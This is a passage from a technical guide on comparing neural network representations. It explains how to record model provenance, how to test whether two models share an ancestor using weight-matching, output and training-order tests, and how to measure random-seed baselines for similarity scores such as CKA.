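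About two thirds of publishers put the training configuration in the README, the text file that introduces a repository, but users most often expected it in a separate configuration file. So it is worth searching the README, configuration files, linked code and paper before marking an entry unknown. To check a base model, most publishers relied on the site's labels, and only 24 per cent of publishers and 15 per cent of users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights.

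Publishers gave lack of time as the main reason for incomplete documentation. In the survey, 64 per cent said it often or always got in the way, while about 10 per cent said the same about secrecy over the base model. Writing to the publisher may therefore fill some gaps. The survey received only 145 replies to 2,535 invitations, and people who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer. If so, lineage tracing is even rarer than these figures suggest.

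### Inferring what the publisher left out

Some missing entries can be recovered from files the model needs to run. A language model on Hugging Face normally comes with a configuration file that lists its number of layers, width and vocabulary size, because the standard software can't build the network without them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot, which contains the path "microsoft/DialoGPT-small" as well as the network's dimensions. This is most likely the model that rockchatbot's maker started from, since the software records where it loaded a model from. An entry based on this evidence belongs in the record as inferred.

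Ajibode and colleagues automated this kind of inference for 317,133 language models by training classifiers to predict missing labels from which settings appear in the configuration file and which tags the repository has. More than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (fine-tuning, quantization, merging and so on) were empty. The classifiers identified the type of model correctly 97.7 per cent of the time and its task 91.3 per cent of the time. With the predictions filled in, the researchers could trace 131,788 chains of reuse from parent to child, up from 31,795.

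Predictions like these help in sorting a large collection, but an error rate of almost one in eleven when predicting the task is high for a comparison of only a few models. The method also predicts only the licence, reuse method, task, model type and training software, not the training data, recipe or seed. Tests on the weights can provide stronger evidence of the parent model than any label.

### Large developers and disclosure laws

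Well-known companies have more resources to document their models, but they often choose not to publish the documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which measures whether a company discloses a particular piece of information about its main model. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Training data, computing power and how people use the models were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

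A company can release a model's weights and still say little about how it made them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release weights. Together with Meta they average 30. IBM also releases weights and scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company that releases weights can also be open about training. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each, but outsiders could not have recorded activations from the assessed models because their weights had not been released.

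Even a perfect score on the index would leave gaps in a provenance record, because several of the data indicators cover only the five largest sources of a given kind and none covers random seeds. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. For newer models, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026. None of them came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. If the research question doesn't dictate which models to study, such a release is more useful than a slightly stronger model with an undocumented training history.

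Legislation may improve the data field. California and the European Union have both passed laws that require developers of advanced AI to publish summaries of their training datasets (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The laws are meant to let copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers check whether developers respected their interests. Such a summary could show that two models both trained on, say, web pages and books, but probably not whether they trained on the same web pages, which is what matters when asking why their representations agree. A data summary also doesn't include the learning rate, the seed or the parent model. Orr argues that the laws also leave hidden the practices and standards companies use to build their datasets, such as how they decide what to keep.

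### Two records compared

The next table gives a record for the first ResNet-50 weight set, based on PyTorch's documentation, and one for rockchatbot, based only on its configuration file. The rockchatbot record illustrates the situation of a researcher who has a model's files but no account of its training data.

| Field | ResNet-50, first weight set | Rockchatbot |
|---|---|---|
| File and revision | Documented: IMAGENET1K_V1 (the researcher adds a checksum) | Unknown: repository name but no revision |
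| Architecture variant | Documented: ResNet V1.5 | Documented: GPT-2 design, 12 layers, width 768 |
| Data | Inferred: ImageNet-1K, from the name of the weights and their 1,000 categories | Unknown |
| Objective | Inferred: classification with labels | Inferred: predicting the next word fragment |
| Recipe | Documented: PyTorch links to it | Mostly unknown: dropout rates and software version only |
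| Seed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parent model | Inferred: none | Inferred: DialoGPT-small |
| Later changes | Inferred: none | Inferred: further training, on unknown data |
| Input processing | Documented: resize to 256, crop to 224, fixed colour scaling | Partly documented: at most 1,024 word fragments |

The ResNet-50 record is enough for a description that other people can check, and it comes close to supporting a causal claim. The two weight sets share an architecture and, it seems, a dataset, so the training recipe is the obvious difference between them. If they are clearly less similar than two networks trained with the same recipe, the change of recipe is probably responsible, though this comparison can't separate the effects of its individual settings. The conclusion also depends on knowing how much the seed alone changes the similarity score, which takes repeated training runs like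 the 25 MultiBERTs.

The record for rockchatbot needs a revision and a checksum before it can support even a description. The researcher can add both in a minute with the files at hand, but nobody could then use the record to attribute a high or low score to data or recipe. The same limit applies to a large open-weight model with undisclosed data, though its objective and training stages may be better documented.

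Rockchatbot's inferred parent matters most when rockchatbot is one of many models in a study. Until a test of the weights settles whether DialoGPT-small is the parent, it is safer to count the two models as one piece of evidence.

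## Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Two fine-tunes of one base model start from the same trained weights, so their representations are alike even before fine-tuning. If a study counts them as separate models, this inherited similarity looks like convergence. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with other models on 200 statements and found an average CKA of 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated ones. Suppose a study compares ten models, four of them from the Llama 2 family, and pairs within the family score 0.96 while all other pairs score 0.24. The six pairs within the family then raise the mean over all 45 pairs from 0.24 to 0.34.

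Since most checkpoints have no documented parent, the researcher often has to test for one. The strongest evidence comes from the weights.

### Matching hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the weights of two models are statistically independent. The hypothesis is true if each training run started from its own random initial weights, even if both runs used the same data. Rejecting it means that one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

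The test relies on the units of a hidden layer having no natural order. Random initialization and the usual optimizers treat all units alike, so shuffling a trained network's hidden units, along with their weights, gives a network that the same training procedure was equally likely to produce. If models A and B are independent, unit 500 of A therefore has no more in common with unit 500 of B than with any other unit in that layer of B. If B is a fine-tune of A, the units keep their places, so unit 500 of A resembles unit 500 of B.

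This symmetry gives a valid p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true) without any retraining. The researcher computes a similarity score s between the weights of A and B, shuffles A's units at random T times, and computes the score s_t after each shuffle. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with s_t ≥ s) / (T + 1)

Under the null hypothesis, the original order is one more random order, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 scores. The p-value is therefore valid for any choice of score and any training data. The choice of score only affects how often the test detects models that share an ancestor.

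With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. It pairs each of the h units in a layer of A with a different unit in the same layer of B, choosing the pairs that make the total cosine similarity of their weights as large as possible. If unit i of A is paired with unit π(i) of B, the rank correlation between the pairing and the original order is

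r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The statistic r is 1 if every unit is paired with its counterpart, and close to 0 for a random pairing. Its distribution under random pairing is known, so each value of r gives a p-value. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent p-values, then combines the p-values from the layers into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values at or below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the program could store. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion word fragments, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cutoff of 0.05 would therefore wrongly link about seven unrelated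 pairs, but a researcher could use a far stricter cutoff and still detect all 69 related pairs.

In a more demanding check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and data order. At four points in training, the p-values from matching weights or activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so similar training alone does not produce a positive result. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than the unrelated model Amber did.

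All this applies to what Zhu and colleagues call the constrained setting, where the models share an architecture and their units are still in their original order. Anyone can defeat the test by shuffling the units of a fine-tuned model. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but produces a high p-value, so a high p-value does not prove that two models are independent.

For the unconstrained setting, Zhu and colleagues use a feature of many recent language models, in which each hidden unit multiplies a "gate" value and an "up" value that come from separate sets of weights. They conjecture that any shuffle that preserves the outputs has to move both together. They pair the units of two models once by gate activations and once by up activations, then measure how well the two pairings agree. For related models, the pairings agree even after the units are shuffled. The method also works on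 models of different widths and on single layers. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B supplied the starting weights for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but on the same 21 models they were spread almost evenly for unrelated pairs and were close to zero for every related pair.

Neither version of the test can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Rockchatbot and DialoGPT-small could go through the constrained test if their layers have the same sizes. A tiny p-value would confirm that they are related, but not that DialoGPT-small is the parent, because any other model from the same family would give a similar result. Knowing that they are related is enough to decide whether to count them as independent evidence.

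### Removing what all trained networks share

Thakur and Khoury published a different weight test in August 2026, based on what they call centered residual signatures. Transformers and ResNets consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. In the simplest case, a block multiplies the input by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_out. The product M = W_out W_in is a d × d matrix, where d is the width of the model.

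Training gives M a large component along the identity matrix. This happens in independently trained models too, so it can't reveal ancestry. A test based on this component alone had an AUROC of 0.417. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the shared component:

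R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries. They treat what is left as one long vector, compute its cosine similarity with the corresponding vector for the other model, and average over blocks. The subtraction lowered the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Shuffling the hidden units has no effect on the score, because the shuffle of W_in and the matching shuffle of W_out cancel in the product.

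Thakur and Khoury's new method perfectly separated related from unrelated models (AUROC 1.0) on 45 pairs of small language models with known histories. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a model with 70 per cent of its weights deleted, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Plain cosine similarity between the weights also separated these pairs perfectly. The new method is more useful when someone has disguised a model. After Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public fine-tunes, cosine similarity lost over 93 per cent of its signal, while the new method's score did not change.

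Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with three documented descendants and seven independently trained models of the same shape. The table shows four of the ten, with the p-values they obtained by matching weights.

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Relation | Signature score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Descendant | 0.996 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| CodeLlama | Descendant | 0.336 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
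| OpenLLaMA | Unrelated | 0.0004 | 0.36 |
| Amber | Unrelated | −0.00003 | 0.36 |

The third descendant scored 0.995, and none of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. CodeLlama scored lower because of its long additional training on code, but its score is still hundreds of times higher than any unrelated model's.

The method's cutoff depends on which independent models are available. Two models count as related if they score higher than the reference model does with every independent model, so with seven independent models the p-value can't be below 1/8. Several descendants of one model count as only one independent model. The two models being compared must also have the same depth and width, which rules out many comparisons in a varied collection.

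### Tests that use only outputs

Researchers who compare activations normally have the weights of both models, but a suspected ancestor may be available only through a paid interface. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this case in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give both models the same random prompts and record how often the next word fragment is the same. This agreement rate has no natural threshold, so they also measure how often the suspected descendant agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They count the pair as related only if its agreement rate is significantly higher than the suspected descendant's rate with every control.

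On two collections totalling over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs that the test linked were related, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships. It needed about 3,000 prompts per model. With more prompts, the test also picked up small similarities between unrelated models, so more of the links were false. The controls matter even more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls from the more varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the links were correct, because a coding model, for example, needs other coding models as controls.

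Even with the published controls, the test can wrongly identify separately trained models as related if their training data is similar. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, applied the test to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for one of them. The two models agreed on 79.8 per cent of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77.1 per cent. The test would have classed the two as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. This error is especially damaging for research on convergence, which looks for separate runs that end up alike.

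Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test based on the order of the training data. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuning does not fully erase this pattern. The researcher samples the base model's training examples, measures the log-probability the suspected descendant assigns to each one, and correlates these values with the examples' positions in the training order. Subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities first removes much of the noise, since some texts are easy for any model to predict. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's probabilities can't depend on the order, so the test's p-value is valid even if both models trained on the same text.

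The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for base models tested on their own data, so the test needs many examples. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning. The main obstacle is that the test requires the ordered training data of one of the models, which few developers publish.

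The same method can also check a model's documentation. A checkpoint called pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no trace of the order of the deduplicated data it was supposedly trained on, but matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so the label is apparently wrong. Anyone using this checkpoint to study how deduplication affects representations would have compared two models trained on the same data.

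### Distilled models

A student model distilled from a teacher inherits behaviour but no weights if it starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent, as do Thakur and Khoury. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students had an average signature score of 0.002, no higher than that of unrelated models. The imitation was mild, since distillation had raised the students' agreement with their teachers by only 1.4 percentage points. But a low score would be correct even if the imitation were stronger, because these tests are meant to detect inherited weights.

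A distilled model may not have been trained from scratch, so a weight test is worth running on it too. When Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-2 with distilgpt2, they got a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³, which makes sense if the student started with some of its teacher's weights.

If the test finds no shared weights but the two models have a high CKA, the researcher can rule out inherited weights as the explanation. The models may still be similar because one was distilled from the other, or because both were distilled from the same teacher. Pairs related by distillation can't support the claim that separate training runs arrive at similar representations on their own. The researcher also can't correct for distillation by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because matching a teacher's outputs does not guarantee similar hidden layers.

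Ruling out distillation takes evidence about the training data and objective. A publisher may not mention that some of the training text came from another model, and no test described here can reliably detect this. Two models' outputs might agree closely because one imitates the other or because their training data is similar. The training-order test could in principle detect a distilled model, because its behaviour depends on the teacher's training run. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on fine-tuned and averaged models, so its power to detect distillation is unknown.

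### Why CKA cannot settle ancestry

REEF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tests for ancestry by computing linear CKA between two models at one layer. A high score counts as evidence that one model derives from the other. At layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.22. The scores stayed above 0.99 after long fine-tuning and above 0.92 after the removal of whole parts of the network, where several older methods failed. This makes REEF useful for its intended purpose of finding unlicensed copies.

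Using CKA to test for shared ancestry makes a study of convergence circular, because a high score may come from either ancestry or convergence. If a researcher removes every pair above 0.8 as probable relatives, no remaining pair can score above 0.8, however strongly independent models converge. The finding that unrelated models have dissimilar representations would then follow from the selection rule. If the researcher instead keeps the high-scoring pairs as evidence of convergence, the models in those pairs may still be related.

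A result in *REEF* shows how easily a test for shared ancestry can go wrong. FuseLLM-7B was trained on the combined output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its CKA was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B, and *REEF* counts all three as correctly identified sources. But linear CKA is the cosine of an angle, and a CKA of 0.9996 means that FuseLLM and Llama-2-7B are only 1.6 degrees apart. If all the scores come from the same layer and statements, Llama-2-7B's own CKA must be between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA and between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT-7B. FuseLLM's scores with those two models would therefore have been almost the same without any distillation, so they are not evidence of it. They also show that models with no shared weights can score far above 0.24, the average for unrelated models.

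Later tests found CKA less accurate at detecting ancestry than the original paper suggests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied REEF to 34 public models and ranked the correct source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. In Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks, CKA had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86, while their own method and plain weight similarity both reached 1.0. Results also depend on the input texts. In *REEF*, the gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on one set and 0.5 on another.

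The constrained weight test avoids the circularity because it relies entirely on the order of the hidden units, which has no effect on CKA. Two independent runs could in theory converge on exactly the same representation, with a CKA of 1, and the test would still classify them as independent because their units would be in unrelated orders. REEF can still help select pairs from a large collection for the weight test, provided its scores don't decide which pairs stay in the study.

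### Counting each group once

After testing, the researcher links every pair of checkpoints that has a documented common ancestor or a positive weight test. All checkpoints connected by a chain of links form one group, and each group counts once. In a study of convergence, the researcher also links teachers to their students, even though a weight test may classify them as independent. A model merged from two others connects its parents' groups, so it may be better to leave it out than to combine two otherwise separate families.

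There are two simple ways to count a group once. The researcher can choose one checkpoint from each group before computing any similarity scores. Or the researcher can keep them all and define the similarity between groups G and H as the average over their members:

S(G, H) = (1 / |G||H|) · Σ s(a, b), summed over all a in G and b in H

The overall result is then the average of S over pairs of groups. It excludes scores within a group, which can be used separately to describe how much fine-tuning changes a representation.

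The eleven checkpoints in the Llama 2 case study form 55 pairs, six of which are within the family of Llama-2-7B and its three descendants. Removing only those six would not be enough, because 28 of the remaining 49 pairs include a family member, so the family would still make up 57 per cent of the average. Counting the family as one group leaves eight groups and 28 pairs of groups. The family is in 7 of those pairs, which reduces its share to 25 per cent.

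Some links will remain uncertain, for example when two models have different widths and no documentation. The researcher can then run the analysis twice, once with the doubtful checkpoints grouped together and once with them counted separately, and report both results. If the evidence for convergence appears only when they are counted separately, it depends on the unverified assumption that they don't share an ancestor.

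## Measuring how much the random seed alone changes the score

Two models trained from different random seeds would differ internally even if they had the same architecture, data and recipe, because training does not fully erase the effect of the seed. A similarity score between two released models reflects this random variation as well as any other differences between them. Researchers can estimate how much of the dissimilarity could be due to chance by using the seed baseline, which is the range of scores between runs that differ only in their seed.

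A similarity score is easier to interpret when compared with a baseline, the score between two runs of the same model that differ only in their random seed. Suppose a transformer and a convolutional network have a CKA of 0.80. If two such runs of the transformer score 0.99, something other than the seed has probably lowered the score between the two networks. If they score only 0.82, then 0.80 is about as high as separate training runs are likely to score. Two models that score above the baseline may share an ancestor, so their weights are worth testing.

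### How to measure the baseline

1. Train several runs with the same architecture, data, objective and recipe. Change both the initial weights and the data order, since two released models will normally differ in both.
2. Take the same checkpoint from each run, usually the last. Record its activations at the layer, and on the probe inputs, that the comparison of the released models uses.
3. Score every pair of runs with the same similarity measure. With m runs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so three runs give 3 scores, five give 10 and ten give 45.
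4. Report the lowest and highest scores as well as the mean, and do this separately for each layer.

In an invented example, a researcher trains five runs and gets these ten CKA scores:

| | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Run 2 | | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Run 3 | | | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Run 4 | | | | 0.79 |

The scores range from 0.74 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.815. A pair of released models scores 0.76, which is below the mean. But runs 3 and 5, which differ only in their seed, scored even lower. The score of 0.76 is therefore not evidence that the released models differ by more than seed variation, though a real difference could be too small to distinguish from that variation.

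All four of the lowest scores involve run 5. If the researcher had stopped after four runs, the range would have been 0.81 to 0.88, and a score of 0.76 would have looked like a real difference. Excluding run 5 afterwards would be a mistake, because the same recipe produced it. Ten scores from five runs are also weaker evidence than ten scores from separate pairs of runs, because each run affects four of the scores.

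The range is more likely to include unusual cases when there are more runs. If one run in twenty is unusual, the chance of seeing at least one is 23 per cent with five runs, 40 per cent with ten and 72 per cent with 25. When the released models come from different recipes, it is best to measure a baseline for each recipe, because some produce more variable representations than others.

### Early comparisons between runs

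Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of one design on ImageNet from different initial weights and got almost equal accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They then compared activations to pair each unit in one network with its most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another. The best correlations ranged from nearly 1, an almost perfect match, down to about 0.3. Many pairings got much worse when each unit could have only one partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a match.

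*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compares networks by matching groups of units. Two groups match if linear combinations of the units in either group can reproduce every unit in the other, within a chosen error. Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each design and dataset, found the largest match between every pair, and averaged the share of units it included. This share was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where filters have few parameters, and often near the output, where accurate networks have to give similar answers.

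The shares varied little from pair to pair and were close to the bottom of the scale. A measure with such a low baseline can hardly detect any further difference, such as one caused by training on other data, because the score has almost no room left to fall. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor way to compare them.

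*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the procedure above. The team trained ten copies each of two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. Accuracy varied by at most 1.5 percentage points within each set of ten. They compared all 45 pairs in each set at every layer, using the same 1,000 images throughout. They measured similarity as the squared correlation between two networks' tables of distances, a form of representational similarity analysis.

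The networks agreed closely in the first layer and less in deeper ones, where mean agreement fell to 44 per cent for one design and 71 per cent for the other. Across ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, mean agreement was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62 per cent, and recovered to 84 per cent in the layer before the output. These percentages are squared correlations, so 44 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.67 when compared with scores that are not squared.

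Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of images from the same ten categories. This reduced agreement between networks about as much as changing only the initial weights did. Someone comparing one network from each image set could easily have attributed the low score to the images, even though changing the seed alone would have produced a similar score. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the networks more consistent but did not remove the differences.

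### Why each measure needs its own baseline

The same runs can look nearly alike or very different depending on the similarity measure. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared five pairs of BERT models whose pretraining differed only in the seed. One of their measures, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), averages canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the representation. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network.

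By contrast, CKA placed layer 7 of the second model closer to layer 7 of the first than the first model's own layers 4 and 10 were. Procrustes distance fell in between, since it could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart. We should therefore expect a low PWCCA score between two released BERT-like models even if they differ only in seed.

Ding and colleagues then used the average distance between seeds as a threshold for a detectable change. They took the last layer of BERT, deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and noted when the distance from the original layer exceeded the threshold. They also measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell positive from negative sentences using the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80 per cent with the full representation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

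| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds the seed threshold | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA was the best of the three measures at matching layers across seeds but the worst at detecting lost components. By this test, a representation could lose most of its useful information about sentiment and still count as within seed variation. A score inside the baseline therefore shows only that this measure, at this layer and on these inputs, cannot distinguish the pair from two models that differ only in seed. It is not evidence that the two representations hold the same information.

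### Language models trained many times

The Pythia family has the largest public set of repeated runs for language models of the current type. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, there are now ten runs per size. Each run used the same data and settings for 143,000 training steps and has 154 saved checkpoints. A new seed changed both the initial weights and how the software packed documents into training sequences, so no two runs saw exactly the same sequences.

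Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds at nearly every model size, but the models often chose different answers. Their agreement on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ended at about 0.5. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and were outliers in accuracy, so a researcher who downloaded only those two would misjudge the family.

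Van der Wal and colleagues also found that small classifiers could extract grammatical and semantic information from every seed's representations about equally well. These tests examine one run at a time, so they don't supply a baseline for CKA, which compares two. Classifiers could extract a word's part of speech from both models even if the CKA between them was low. Anyone can compute the CKA baseline from the released checkpoints.

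Variation between seeds changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of models from the same collection, with five seeds per size. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. They diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions varied most for rare words and for content words such as nouns and verbs.

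These differences are in output, so they don't translate directly into differences in hidden layers. They are still a good reason to compare final checkpoints with a baseline from final checkpoints, because a baseline from the middle of training could be too wide or too narrow.

Parts of a model can vary much more between runs than the whole. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads, the transformer components that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. They used small GPT-like models in 26 configurations, training each one 50 times if it had two, four or eight layers and five times if it had twelve. For every head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other runs, then averaged these similarities.

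In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between heads was about 1.0 in the first layer, 0.70 in the fifth, and higher again near the output. Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above zero, and 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Heads were less stable on longer prompts. In deeper layers, less stable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were weak.

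The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was consistently more stable than the attention heads. Bali and colleagues measured stability with CKA for the residual stream and with the cosine similarity of attention patterns for the heads, so part of the gap may be due to the different measures.

Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately, also made the attention heads clearly more stable in the deeper models. It barely changed how well the models predicted text and had no major effect on the residual stream. A seed baseline from a model trained with Adam may therefore be too wide for the attention heads of a model trained with AdamW, but about right for its residual stream.

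### Small changes early in training

Seed variation is hard to avoid because training amplifies tiny differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on identical batches in the same order. One of their measures of how far apart the copies had moved was the loss barrier, the rise in training loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large barrier means the copies ended up in different regions of good solutions.

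Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of training. Earlier and larger changes also led to greater distances between the final representations, as measured by an angular version of CKA. Wider, shallower networks and a slower learning-rate warm-up reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it.

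Recording a seed may not be enough to reproduce a model, because graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, and a difference that small may grow if it occurs early in training. Kwok and colleagues changed networks' weights before fine-tuning and found that pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones. Repeated fine-tunes of one pretrained model therefore vary too little to serve as a baseline for models trained from scratch. The stability of fine-tuning also depends on the task, and longer pretraining reduced it for some language models.

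Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay increased the barriers between copies. This finding does not necessarily contradict the greater stability of attention heads under AdamW, because two networks could have distant weights and similar attention patterns. Barriers depend on where the final weights lie, while the comparison of attention heads depends on what the networks compute on a set of prompts.

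The order of the training data can leave a lasting difference even when the initial weights are the same. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

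In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, the CKA between partners, averaged over two layers, was still 0.139 below 1, and the partners disagreed on about 3 per cent of the test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the shortfall in CKA persisted and was 0.190 after 50,000 updates of common training. Networks that learned upright and rotated digits in opposite orders showed a similar difference, so the effect did not depend on splitting the digits.

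The differing representations were about equally useful when new linear classifiers had 500 labelled examples per digit. With 50, one training order had a small advantage. Mutlu used a very small network and no weight decay. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, weight decay helped separate runs to agree.

The experiment also lacks a seed baseline, because Mutlu did not compare the reversed pairs with pairs that learned the digits in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently. Early changes grow easily, so ordinary shuffling might produce part of the 0.139. The result shows that representations can remain different after long common training, but not how much of the difference comes from reversing the tasks.

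### Seeds that affect what a model can learn

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a case in which the random seed determined whether a model could learn a new skill. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The data did not include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer the map from these statements.

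Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The training questions used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two. The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5 per cent of one another, yet accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30. Median accuracy on new questions of the trained kind was 0.89, so an ordinary test using such questions would not have revealed the low accuracy on mixed ones.

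Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models were in the group of 15. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were in it. Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline. No set of initial weights was good regardless of data order. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, a run's original accuracy did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other orders.

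To test whether the representation was the cause, they copied it from one model to another. They chose one of the three best runs as a teacher and continued pretraining two poor runs while pulling their layer-5 activations towards the teacher's, and they kept doing this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained the poor runs to imitate the teacher's predictions, the predictions became more similar but accuracy stayed at 0.07. Pulling the activations towards the poor model's own earlier state did not help either.

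The copies were less accurate than the teacher, which had scored at least 0.40, so the transfer was only partial. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the true coordinates as part of their representation raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. Giving each city the wrong coordinates left accuracy at 0.17, so the shape of the internal map was probably responsible for the increase.

Yang and Park repeated the transfer with Pythia models on two-step reasoning questions. For a 160-million-parameter model, copying the representation of a stronger seed raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 0.256 to 0.403. At 410 million parameters, the transfer helped in 22 of 24 tests on deep layers. Copying early layers had no effect at either size. The experiment shows that differences within the seed baseline can affect behaviour, though how often seeds matter this much in large commercial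 models is unknown.

### Why seeds can matter a lot and hardly at all

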